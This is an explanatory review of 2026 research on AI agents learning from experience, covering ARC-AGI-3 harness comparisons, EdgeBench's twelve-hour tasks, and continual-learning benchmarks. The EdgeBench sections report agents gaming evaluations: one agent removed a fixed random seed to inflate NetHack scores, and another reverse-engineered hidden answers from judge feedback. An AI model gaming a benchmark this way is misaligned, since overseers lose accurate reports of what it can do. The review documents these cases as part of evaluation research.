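ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found the same tendency in a more precise form. Astra invented a shorthand for each game and used it to record objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans. In a game about adjustable mechanisms, one note read `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, a plan for three changes to the parts coloured 8 and 10. In another game, `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` gave the turn number, the player's position, what it was carrying and which way it faced. Notes like these are short enough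 to keep for a whole game, contain the information needed for the next decision, and are much easier to check against a new result than a loose description of the screen.

At its highest reasoning effort and with its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96.0% of levels, and an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even when they won. It now finds that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

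The comparison favours Astra in some ways. People in the test centre earned $5 for each game they completed and nothing for saving moves, so they had little reason to think hard before pressing a key. Astra's thinking didn't count against it. The 99.9% run also cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses. Astra was therefore more efficient than people only in the number of actions it took, but a brute-force player could not have produced such low counts.

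### The same model with two memories

With the *Standard harness*, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The *Provider Adapter* harness used features that OpenAI had built for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact the conversation when it got long. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at every level of reasoning effort. The table rounds costs to the nearest thousand dollars.

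| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

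Both harnesses used the same games and model weights. Reasoning effort made a large difference when Astra had only its notes, but hardly any when it kept more. On games that both harnesses completed, including public ones, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total and were about 3.7 times as fast. A model that loses a conclusion has to work it out again, which takes more tokens, more actions or both.

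Preserved reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gain. In the bottom row, reasoning was turned off, so there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Much of that rise probably came from the longer record of what Astra had done and seen. ARC Prize changed both features at once, so its results can't separate their effects.

Oddly, low reasoning effort did worse than none with the Standard harness, possibly because a model with no hidden reasoning must think in its visible reply, where its thoughts can be carried forward. A model with a little hidden reasoning may work something out there, fail to copy it into its notes and lose it. ARC Prize doesn't offer an explanation, and this one would need to be tested.

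OpenAI had already raised the issue in July. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%, and The Decoder reports that the harness in that test discarded the model's reasoning after every action. For *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI preserved the reasoning and turned on compaction. Sol then completed all six levels of `cd82`, the paint game. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. ARC Prize replied that it used the same setup for every developer to keep the comparison fair.

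Both sides have a point, because the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness requires a model to decide which discoveries are worth writing down, a skill an agent needs whenever its context runs out. The Provider Adapter shows how well the model can learn when it doesn't have to make that decision after every move. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter. That is a reason to compare companies on the Standard score, but the 99.9% is still a real result for Astra. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

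In Belcak and colleagues' tests, a short written state was enough for fixing bugs in well-known software, where a model may fill gaps with what it learned in training. It can't do that in a game whose rules exist nowhere else, and Astra scored between 36 and 81 percentage points lower in these games when it kept only a written state. The Provider Adapter also compacts, so compaction itself did little harm. The drop seems to come from reducing everything to notes after each action, before the model knows which details will matter.

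### Keeping the rules as a program

Several teams recorded discoveries more formally, by having their agents write the rules as a program that predicts what each action will do. Rodionov's *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an early version, in which the agent keeps its current hypothesis as a set of Python functions. After every change, the agent checks whether the program still agrees with earlier observations, and it replaces special cases with simpler general rules as evidence accumulates.

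Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, developed the idea into a harness with separate tools for testing and planning. The agent writes a program P that computes

(ô′, *z*′) = P(*z*, *o*, *a*)

where *o* is what the agent sees now, *a* is an action, *z* is the program's own memory and ô′ is its prediction of what the agent will see next. The agent then works in a cycle:

1. It writes or revises P.
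2. The harness replays every past action through P and lists the predictions that were wrong. P passes only if there are none.
3. The agent sets a target, which may be winning the level or reaching a situation that would test an uncertain rule. The harness searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the target inside P, at no cost in real actions.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time. At the first wrong prediction, it cancels the rest and shows the agent what happened.

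In one example from `ls20`, the program predicts that a key will stay orange, but the key turns blue. The harness stops, and the agent learns that it has missed a rule about colour. The spring models had no such check. Opus 4.7 could keep its teleporting theory because nothing made it write down what the theory predicted.

On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with Schema and 58.7% with Claude Code, a general coding harness that also lets a model run programs and keep notes. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 86.1% with Schema and 45.4% with Claude Code. Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of Schema and tested Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the longest human baselines.

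| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check against past actions | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| No stopping at a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

Having the agent stop when a prediction was wrong made the most difference. Without this, 58% of its actions came after the program had made a wrong prediction in the same plan. In one level, the agent assumed it could reuse a refuelling station, continued for 42 actions after the first sign that it couldn't, and ran out of energy. Using a program instead of prose notes also helped. In a level about fitting rotating pieces together, the agent with prose notes kept going back over the same rules and took 1,219 actions, compared with 279 for the agent with a program. These figures cover one model and ten games, so the smaller differences may rank differently with other models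 or games.

Other entries on ARC Prize's community leaderboard had mixed results with the same approach. *Tycho* (2026), which can hand the building and testing of a program to a separate builder, reports 100% on the public games. Rodionov reports 99.0%, at a cost of $400. *OPINE-World* (2026) uses one agent to play and another to rewrite the program and try to prove it wrong, and it reached 78.4%. Two other systems that write programs scored only 38.1% and 19.8%. The entries use different models and budgets, so their scores don't establish which design is best, but the two low scores show that writing a program isn't enough on its own.

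A harness may also contain part of the solution. ARC Prize put as much human knowledge as it could into one, which scored 95.3% on the public games. For this reason, the foundation doesn't count public scores as evidence of general ability. *ARC-AGI-3* supports this with a harness that Duke University researchers built when they could see only three games. With that harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The paper concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games, but it also reports that neither game was among the three, so the Duke harness did carry over to one unseen game.

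Strong models may come to need less of this help. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with a sandbox for running code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and deal with moving patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what it observed. It built much of what Schema supplies without being given Schema's cycle. A much smaller model, with 27 billion weights, won a June prize for open-source entries. It plays by writing Python, and its makers told ARC Prize (2026) that hand-made tools made it worse and that it did better when it improvised.

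### Whether practice on similar games explains the result

Developers could also have raised their scores by training models on large numbers of similar games. ARC Prize believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests, which used coloured-grid puzzles. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received a puzzle as numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which are the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

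ARC Prize says its official leaderboard focuses on models that nobody has specially prepared for the games. But ARC Prize can't inspect a company's training data. In its report on Astra, it calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation and doesn't discuss whether OpenAI had trained on similar games. In its July article, OpenAI attributes Sol's higher scores to the two settings. That explains the difference between two runs of one model, but not why Astra is so much better than Sol.

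Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers. The scored games are hidden and differ from the public ones, although the foundation admits a small risk of leaks because it has to send the games through the developers' servers. Memorised solutions should also have worked with either harness, but with the Standard harness Astra failed many games that it won when it could keep more of what it had found, so it must have been learning about the games as it played.

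Practice on similar games could still have taught Astra how to explore them. The best evidence that its skill doesn't depend on practice with games that look like ARC's comes from DiG-bench, a set of games with hidden rules published in August 2026. The player sees only short strings of letters, numbers and symbols, so practice on coloured grids like ARC's would hardly have prepared Astra for these games. In one, the player asks whether strings of its choice satisfy a secret rule, then has to classify new strings, losing a life for each mistake. Zeng and colleagues found that with a basic harness, Astra won 19 of the 21 public games at maximum effort and 11 at medium effort. With Schema, it won all 21 at maximum effort and 19 at medium effort. At medium effort, it lost 34 lives with Schema and 96 with the basic harness.

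OpenAI may still have trained Astra more broadly, on many kinds of puzzle with hidden rules, much as DeepMind did with AdA. Even then, Astra had to learn each new game from its own actions. But its skill would depend on practice at finding hidden rules in puzzles, and it might be much weaker at an unfamiliar task that doesn't resemble a puzzle. Only OpenAI knows how much of this training there was.

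### What closed games leave out

The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A player that sees a key turn blue has learned a rule from a single observation. Astra's success is therefore weak evidence of how it would explore when results are noisy, as they were in the five-button test.

Schema's check relies on the same property, because a program passes only if it reproduces the whole history without a mistake. In an environment with any randomness, even a program with all the right rules would fail, and the agent would have to judge whether a wrong prediction came from chance or a missing rule. Zeng and colleagues' method would then need a statistical test instead of a strict one.

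Each game's complete rules also fit into a short program. Only the player's moves change anything, players can restart a level, and the game makes it clear when they have won. ARC Prize itself says that such tightly bounded games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The booking tool is similarly small and consistent, so an agent like Astra should learn it easily. A company's whole delivery system is harder because other people change the records while the agent works, some actions can't be reversed, and a booking that looks successful may turn out to be wrong a week later.

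They are also short. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, and even Astra's longest games covered far less ground than a working day.

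## Day-long tasks with feedback: EdgeBench in July 2026

ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the company that owns TikTok, built *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) from longer and messier tasks than the ARC-AGI-3 games. The researchers gave agents at least 12 hours on each of the 134 tasks and tracked their scores throughout. METR counts each attempt at a task as a success or a failure, which lets others estimate a hazard rate. EdgeBench instead gives partial credit, so an agent that gets stuck on one part of a task can still gain points on another.

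### Twelve hours with a judge

The tasks fall into six families:

- 39 in science and machine learning, such as forecasting solar power
- 36 in software engineering, such as rewriting the program git in another language
- 19 in combinatorial optimisation, such as planning delivery routes
- 19 in professional knowledge work, such as pricing insurance
- 13 in formal mathematics, where a computer checks the proofs
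- 8 games, including NetHack

For tasks where the team recorded human experts' working time, the average was 57.2 hours. The team left out tasks that are hard mainly because the agent has to read a screen.

EdgeBench tested five models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and two Chinese models, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The plan was to run each model on each task three times for 12 hours, or about 24,000 hours in all. Longer runs and side experiments helped bring the total to roughly 38,000 hours. Some runs broke down, so a few averages are based on only one or two runs.

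One of the science tasks shows the two ways agents get feedback. In 2015, the two LIGO detectors, at Hanford and Livingston in the United States, recorded a gravitational wave from two merging black holes. The agent receives the recordings and has to reproduce the published analysis: the waveform at each detector, a spectrogram for each (a chart of how strong every frequency is at every moment), and the speed and separation of the black holes as they merged.

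The agent works in a sealed-off computer environment that holds the data and some checking tools. It can run code there any number of times, read the errors and try again. To find out how close its answer is, it must submit its work to a judge in a second environment, which holds the hidden reference results. The judge scores the five parts, and the agent must wait two minutes before submitting again. Every half hour, the harness also scores the agent's current work without showing the agent the result.

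### The fitted curve

Averaged over all 134 tasks, each model's score climbs quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Zhu and colleagues describe this with

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid / t)^β)

where *t* is the number of hours worked. *Smax* is the ceiling that the score approaches, and *tmid* is the time at which it reaches half of that ceiling. The exponent β sets how abrupt the climb is. When β is 1, working twice as long as *tmid* brings the score to 67% of the ceiling. When β is 0.5, it brings the score to only 59%.

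For Opus 4.8, the ceiling is 0.55, *tmid* is 0.8 hours and β is 0.93, which gives

S(2) = 0.55 / (1 + (0.8/2)^0.93) ≈ 0.39

S(12) = 0.55 / (1 + (0.8/12)^0.93) ≈ 0.51

The measured averages were 39.0 and 51.3 out of 100. According to the curve, another 12 hours would add only about 2 points.

| Model | Ceiling | Hours to half the ceiling | β | Measured at 2 hours | Measured at 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
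| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55 | 0.8 | 0.93 | 39.0 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 36.8 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52 | 1.2 | 0.49 | 29.7 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63 | 4.8 | 0.44 | 26.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34 | 0.9 | 0.93 | 23.3 | 31.0 |

GLM-5.1 has the highest ceiling, although it was in fourth place after 12 hours. If its curve held, it would overtake Opus 4.8 after about 15 days of continuous work. Nobody ran it for nearly that long, and according to the paper, a ceiling applies only to the period the curve was fitted on.

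### Solved parts that unlock others

Zhu and colleagues explain the curve by picturing a task as a network of small pieces, each worth some points. Solving one piece makes the pieces connected to it easier. In the gravitational-wave task, for example, one agent centred its analysis on the moment of the merger, which improved a waveform and both spectrograms at the same time.

Let *x* be the share of the reachable points that the agent has earned so far. If solved pieces help with unsolved ones, progress should depend on how many there are of each:

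dx / d(ln t) = β × x × (1 − x)

When *x* is 0.1, the right-hand side is only 0.09β, because the agent has little to build on. It rises to 0.25β when *x* is 0.5 and falls back to 0.09β when *x* is 0.9, because little remains to be solved. Solving this equation gives the fitted curve.

The equation uses the logarithm of time because the paper assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the searching a piece requires. If each step doubles the searching, an agent that solves the first piece after one hour solves the next ones after two, four and eight hours.

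The derivation needs strong assumptions. It assumes that solved pieces help unsolved ones about equally across the whole network, which is doubtful in a proof where everything depends on one lemma. It also assumes that different tasks reach their halfway points at about the same time. The network is hypothetical, and the paper doesn't map one for any task.

A simpler account would produce nearly the same curve. In it, solving one piece never helps with another, and each piece takes its own amount of time, from minutes to weeks. If these times are spread widely enough, the average score still rises in an S-shape when plotted against the logarithm of time. A good fit therefore can't show that agents build on what they have found.

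### How much the fit proves

The curve fits very closely, with an average R² of 0.998. When fitted to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the rest of each model's 12-hour average to within about a point. It also fit runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks, though those runs included only some of the models.

Other S-shaped curves fit nearly as well. The table gives the typical error of each, in points out of 100.

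| Curve | Error |
|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid (the paper's choice) | 0.390 |
| Log-probit | 0.398 |
| Log-Gompertz | 0.402 |
| Weibull | 0.404 |
| Straight line in log time | 0.717 |

The data count against the straight line, but a difference of 0.008 points is too small to choose between the first two curves. The simpler account predicts the log-probit curve if the pieces' times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can't separate the two, and prefer their curve because of the explanation they propose for it. Their high R² is also weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging hundreds of scores that never fall gives a smooth rising line, and a curve with three adjustable numbers can follow most such lines closely.

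Progress on a single task does not follow the average curve. Some runs improve steadily, while others stay flat for hours and then jump. On one task about mapping the seabed's electrical properties, Opus 4.8 averaged 41.9 with a standard deviation of 47.4 between runs, so it did very well in some and badly in others. All five models scored exactly 15 on a set of proofs about Turing machines. The fitting error shrinks steadily as more tasks are averaged. A company could use the curve to estimate how a large batch of jobs will progress, but not to predict when a particular agent will get unstuck.

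Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, reanalysed the published EdgeBench averages together with data from AutoLab, a similar benchmark. An S-shaped curve in log time did better than a straight line in eight of ten task categories. But when they predicted later scores from earlier ones, using a separate curve for each model gave an average error of 2.52 points, compared with 3.10 for assuming no further progress. Low errors are not very hard to achieve here because late gains are small.

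Average scores kept rising, but the share of models that improved on a given task fell from 83% in the first interval examined to 48% in the last. A rule that stopped runs with poor prospects would have saved 31% of the time on EdgeBench and lost 1.2 points.

The closest work to an independent replication is *Avalon-M1* (2026), a November paper about organisations of agents in which a "CEO" agent hires others. It fits the same formula to 784 new runs on 49 EdgeBench tasks. A single agent reached half its ceiling after 0.30 hours, and the organisations took 0.34 to 0.38 hours because they first had to hire and plan. The formula can therefore describe runs from outside ByteDance, but *Avalon-M1* does not compare it with alternatives, which would be a stronger test. Other groups can make that comparison on part of the benchmark. The project's web page, ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), announces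 the release of 51 tasks, including all eight games but only 4 of the 39 science tasks.

### One long run against six short ones

All of these curves show the best score so far, which never falls, so extra attempts alone can raise it. Suppose six unconnected attempts score 10, 20, 20, 30, 30 and 40. Their average is 25, but the best of two attempts picked at random averages 31, and the best of all six is 40.

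Zhu and colleagues saw agents exploit this while building the benchmark. One agent had to write a program that plays NetHack, a dungeon game in which luck matters a lot. The agent removed a fixed random seed to make its results vary more, then kept submitting. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484. The team now scores such programs on several hidden versions of the game, which makes a lucky result less likely.

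To find out how much repeated guessing could explain, the team ran Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks in two ways, each taking 12 hours per task. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its files, feedback and history. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, the harness wiped everything between them, and only the best attempt counted. To compare the two at four hours, for example, the team took the better score from every possible pair of the six attempts and averaged those scores, as in the invented example.

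The continuous runs stayed ahead throughout, reaching 43.0 after 12 hours, compared with 36.1 for the best of six restarts. This is the most important result in the paper, because the restarts had the same total time and six chances at a lucky run. It also counts against the simplest explanation of the curve, in which earlier progress never helps with later progress.

The 6.9 points may not all have come from learning, because the restarted agents lost their files as well as their feedback. An agent may need more than two hours just to write a whole compiler. Six short attempts would then yield six unfinished compilers, while one uninterrupted run could score higher even if the agent learned nothing from the judge's comments. A third group of runs could separate the two effects by keeping the files after each two-hour stretch but deleting the feedback, the notes and the conversation.

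### What the agent has to keep

The paper includes another version of that test in which agents lost only the conversation. The harness started a new conversation at least every two hours but kept the files and a progress report. The agent updated the report, and the harness added the judge's feedback to it. On 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 with these restarts and 42.6 in a continuous session. GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 with restarts and 26.1 without.

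Differences this small mean little, since results for single tasks swung by tens of points in both directions. But losing the conversation evidently did no great harm, so the files and the written record probably held most of what these agents needed. Astra lost far more in ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep only its notes, but there it had to rely on them after every move and had no half-built program on disk showing what it had worked out.

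A larger context still helped Opus 4.8. The team ran it on 42 tasks with a context of either 200,000 or 1 million tokens, keeping the files and harness the same. With the larger context, it scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. The gap narrowed slightly, perhaps because the agent with the smaller context could reread its files or repeat a test. If that agent had kept losing discoveries permanently, the gap should have widened.

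This result also makes the models harder to compare. Opus 4.8 mostly ran with a context of 1 million tokens, while the harness compacted the GPT models' context at 256,000 and the two Chinese models' at 200,000. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 2.9 points overall, and its larger context could account for the entire difference.

### From 42.8 to 67.0 on one task

On the gravitational-wave task, GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions in 12 hours, but only 27 of them raised its best score by 0.1 points or more.

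The agent's first working version scored 42.8. The judge's scores showed that the black holes' motion was a weak part, so the agent replaced a noisy estimate of the signal's frequency and reached 47.1. It then split the waveform mismatch into three problems: the timing of the signal, its place in the spectrogram and the alignment of the two detectors. Working on these separately brought the score to 52.3 by the fourth hour.

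General improvements to the signal processing then stopped helping. The motion of the black holes was still the largest gap in the score, and it counted for 30% of the total. Over the next hour, the agent used 17 submissions to adjust the masses in its model, and the score for that part rose from 64.2 to 89.0. This added about 7.4 points to the total (0.30 × 24.8), the biggest jump of the run. The agent left that part alone afterwards and spent most of the remaining time on the Hanford waveform, whose score rose from about 47 to 95, adding another 7 points to the total.

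The agent used the separate scores to decide where to work, kept what was already good and changed one part at a time. Blind guessing would probably not have produced this sequence. Restarting every two hours would have discarded the calibrated model that the later repairs depended on.

It is harder to judge what the agent learned. With hundreds of submissions and a score for each part, it could tune its numbers towards the hidden answer without understanding the signal any better. During development, an agent on a fluid-flow task used the judge's error figures from over 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers. It stored them in a table and scored a perfect 1.000, while the best solution based on physics scored 0.165. The team responded by limiting submissions and giving less revealing feedback.

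GPT-5.5 did nothing so crude, but Zhu and colleagues attribute much of its score to calibration and parameter search, which they note doesn't replace a sound end-to-end analysis. Its spectrograms still scored only 42.7 and 44.7 at the end. The agent also had no internet access, but the 2015 detection is one of the best-known results in modern physics, so its training data probably included the masses of the two black holes.

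### Whether agents learn twice as fast every three months

Zhu and colleagues also report that the learning speed of the best agents doubles roughly every three months. They define learning speed as the points an agent gains in its first two hours. To keep prior knowledge from distorting the comparison, they picked 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, around 7 out of 100.

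The models came out between September 2025 and May 2026. The gain grew about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex in September and GPT-5.5 in April, which means it doubled about every 74 days. The three-month doubling time comes from a line fitted through the two best models at each release date. Only the GPT models submitted more often with later releases, so submission frequency doesn't explain the trend. A larger share of the later models' submissions set a new best score, which the researchers take as a sign that the models learned more from each submission.

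However, equal first scores don't guarantee equal knowledge. Suppose two programmers write first drafts of a puzzle-solving program, and both drafts crash on most inputs and score 7. One programmer already knows the standard techniques, and the other has to work them out. The first needs feedback only to fix her bugs, so she will be far ahead after two hours, although she has learned less. Newer models could be in her position, because they have generally had more training on programming and research tasks. Better starting knowledge would also give them better ideas about what to try, which would explain why more of their submissions succeed.

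The reanalysis by Zheng and colleagues gives some support to both sides. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started the formal mathematics tasks with similar scores, but their scores then diverged, so a model's starting score and its later growth are at least partly separate. However, Zheng and colleagues could predict much of that growth with the help of the models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, which reflect what a model could do before the run began. The evidence is suggestive at best, because each category had only four or five models.

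Learning speed also depends on things that have little to do with learning, such as how fast a model writes, because a faster model gets more done in two hours. The gain is again a rise in the best score so far, and the researchers compared long runs with restarts only for Opus 4.8, so they don't know how much of each model's gain came from repeated tries. The doubling also can't continue for long on these tasks, because an agent that starts at 7 can gain at most 93 points.

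ByteDance Seed nevertheless presents the trend on its web page as a fact about how fast AI learns from environments in general. Good evidence shows that models released in spring 2026 gained far more points in two hours than those released the previous autumn, but attributing the difference to faster learning would take another experiment. Researchers could give every model the same two hours, hide the judge's feedback, and track progress with the harness's silent scoring. Agents would still learn from their own local tests, but if the newer models kept their whole lead, better use of the judge's feedback could not explain it.

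## Whether practice on one attempt helps the next, June to December 2026

Claude Opus 4.8 got further in one unbroken twelve-hour run than in the best of six two-hour restarts, but it spent that run on a single unfinished project. Several benchmarks from the second half of 2026 instead measure whether an agent improves from one attempt to the next, as a clerk who has booked fifty deliveries should be quicker at booking a new one. They give the agent a series of attempts and let it keep its history, its notes or both.

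### The same agent with and without its past

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) is a test made up of six series of related problems. Each series has shared regularities that an agent can find only by working through the problems.

One series has 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews. The tables and columns have cryptic names, and prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share it leaves unused. Once it has worked out the price format, it should need fewer queries. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change column formats, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

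In the other five series, the agent works on an unfamiliar codebase, forecasts sales, plays poker, makes predictions from studies of disease outbreaks, and maps radio transmitters. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help with it.

To separate learning from starting skill, the researchers ran each system both with its history and with a fresh start for every problem. The difference between the two scores is the *learning gain*. To compare series with different kinds of reward, they divided it by the room for improvement:

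G = (r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀)

Here r₁ is the average reward with the history, r₀ is the average with fresh starts, and r_max is the highest possible average. If r_max is 1 and an agent's average rises from 0.2 to 0.4, its gain is 0.2/0.8, or 25%.

Prior knowledge raises both averages, and the system gets one attempt at each problem either way. The researchers ran each system five times to reduce the effect of luck.

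They reported reward separately, on a scale where GPT-5.4 with fresh starts scores 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad gained 18.2% but had a reward of only 3.5%, so it learned a fair amount from a low starting point. A company choosing an agent would care more about the reward.

### Where the history helped

The best system, Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, had a learning gain of 25.4%. On sales forecasting, its reward rose by the third problem and stayed up, while the reward of the version that started fresh on each problem remained erratic.

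The system also improved steadily at mapping transmitters. In this series, the agent receives 90 scans of a radio band and must report after each one which frequencies have a transmitter, including any that are currently silent. An agent with no record of earlier scans cannot know about the silent ones. The gain therefore shows that the system could maintain a growing list of transmitters, which is useful but requires less insight than finding a rule.

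The results differed on the database questions, where the reward often fell to zero with fresh starts. Keeping the history mostly prevented these drops but did not make the reward rise steadily.

The history made almost no difference on the codebase or at poker. This may not always be a failure to learn. A coding agent can search the files again for each problem, and if the search is quick, remembering the result saves little time. The disease studies are a clearer failure, because both versions scored close to zero even though the experts had judged the hidden structure learnable. The system seems to have followed chance correlations in the data.

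Asawa and colleagues also found that agents often kept an early wrong belief after feedback contradicted it. Opus 4.7 did the same in ARC-AGI-3 with its theory about teleporting.

### Plain history and special memory systems

Some systems used a program to manage the model's memory instead of giving it the full history. One such program, a notepad, has the model rewrite a set of notes that the harness shows it at the next step. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten that seem most relevant. ACE keeps a playbook and updates it after every problem. Claude Code and Codex condense the conversation as it grows.

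| Model | Memory | Learning gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | $27 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | $14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% | $13 |
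| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2% | $15 |

In the table, dedicated memory systems gave no reliable advantage over plain history. The paper goes further and concludes that plain history outperforms them, but Mem0 tied with plain history, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with the notepad. Most of the gains also have margins of error of 3 to 6 percentage points, and the margin for GPT-5.4 with its full history is 9 points.

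With a plain history, there is no need to decide in advance what will matter. Asawa and colleagues found that the memory systems added false generalisations and preserved outdated beliefs. A model with the plain history can at least reread it and reach a different conclusion. But the history usually fits into the context only because the series contain just tens of problems, and a year of work would not fit.

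The researchers also split each gain into two parts, the gain on the first problem after the environment changes, when the agent can use only older knowledge, and the gain on the problems that follow, when it can learn from new feedback. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad did best on the first part, so its notes did preserve knowledge that stayed true after a change. Full history and Claude Code did best on the second. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's gain with full history came from repeated exposure to the same version of the environment.

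### Thirty playthroughs without improvement

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) gave a more discouraging result in July. Epoch, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had agents repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game in which the player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and it requires little spatial reasoning. The benchmark, EBR-bench, uses only the first five in-game days, which contain 21 objectives and take an experienced player two to four hours.

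The agents received the rulebook, a card database and a map, and Epoch encouraged them to take notes. It told them that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count, so they could experiment in the earlier ones. Across 30 playthroughs, the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives that an experienced player had reached. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but they started out better and learned no more from practice than the older models did.

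Epoch traced much of the problem to a mechanic called fatigue. Creatures and obstacles that the player hasn't dealt with remove cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert keeps fatigue to about 0.6 cards per round. Random play costs 3.5 cards per round, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both averaged 2.1. Epoch's figures for the length of a day fit a simple formula:

rounds per day ≈ 24 / (1 + *f*)

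where 24 is the size of the deck, *f* is the fatigue per round, and the 1 stands for a card that the deck seems to lose each round anyway. This gives 15 rounds for the expert, 7.7 for the agents and 5.3 for random play. The agents therefore had about half as much time as the expert to complete objectives. They tended to chase objectives while threats were still active, and they didn't stop doing so with practice.

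The models also experimented very little. Players build a deck before each playthrough, and Epoch estimates that the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. The main choices (four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles) give 32 types of deck, but each model used one type in 50% to 100% of its practice playthroughs. The older GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro wasted practice playthroughs 21 to 24 by ending them as fast as it could to reach the ones that counted. Gemma 2 had also explored too little in the bandit experiments.

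Epoch tested whether the agents lacked only knowledge by giving them a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. The agents completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives with it but remained well below the expert. Epoch later wrote a more specific guide, with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions, and reports that it had a larger effect. Advice such as "deal with threats first" evidently left the agents with much to work out, as the rules in CL-bench's documents did for the models tested on it.

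The flat scores are good evidence that these agents didn't learn much, but a small improvement could have gone unnoticed because Epoch ran each model only one to three times and the results were noisy. Epoch also informally tried Claude Code, Codex and code execution, and saw no significant improvement.

### Ten playthroughs minus two

A flat line across 30 playthroughs can also hide learning. An agent that tries out weak decks on purpose will score low during practice and may still have learned which deck to use at the end. At the end of July, as Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains, Epoch switched to a measure much like that of Asawa and colleagues:

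learning gain = best of the last two playthroughs out of ten − best of two playthroughs when the agent gets only two

In the short runs, the agent knows that it has no time to practise and must score as high as it can immediately. Both numbers are the better of two results, so a lucky playthrough raises them about equally, and the difference between them shows the effect of eight extra playthroughs. Anything the agent learns from its first playthrough and uses in its second can raise both numbers, so the measure probably misses the quickest learning. Epoch also increased the number of runs per model to at least ten, but later cut it to five so that it could run more kinds of experiment.

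The scores depended heavily on when the harness compacted the context. Epoch compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction at about 90% of the model's limit. With the earlier compaction, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher (2.8 of the 21 objectives), while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower (2.5 objectives). Changing this one setting can therefore affect scores as much as eight practice games.

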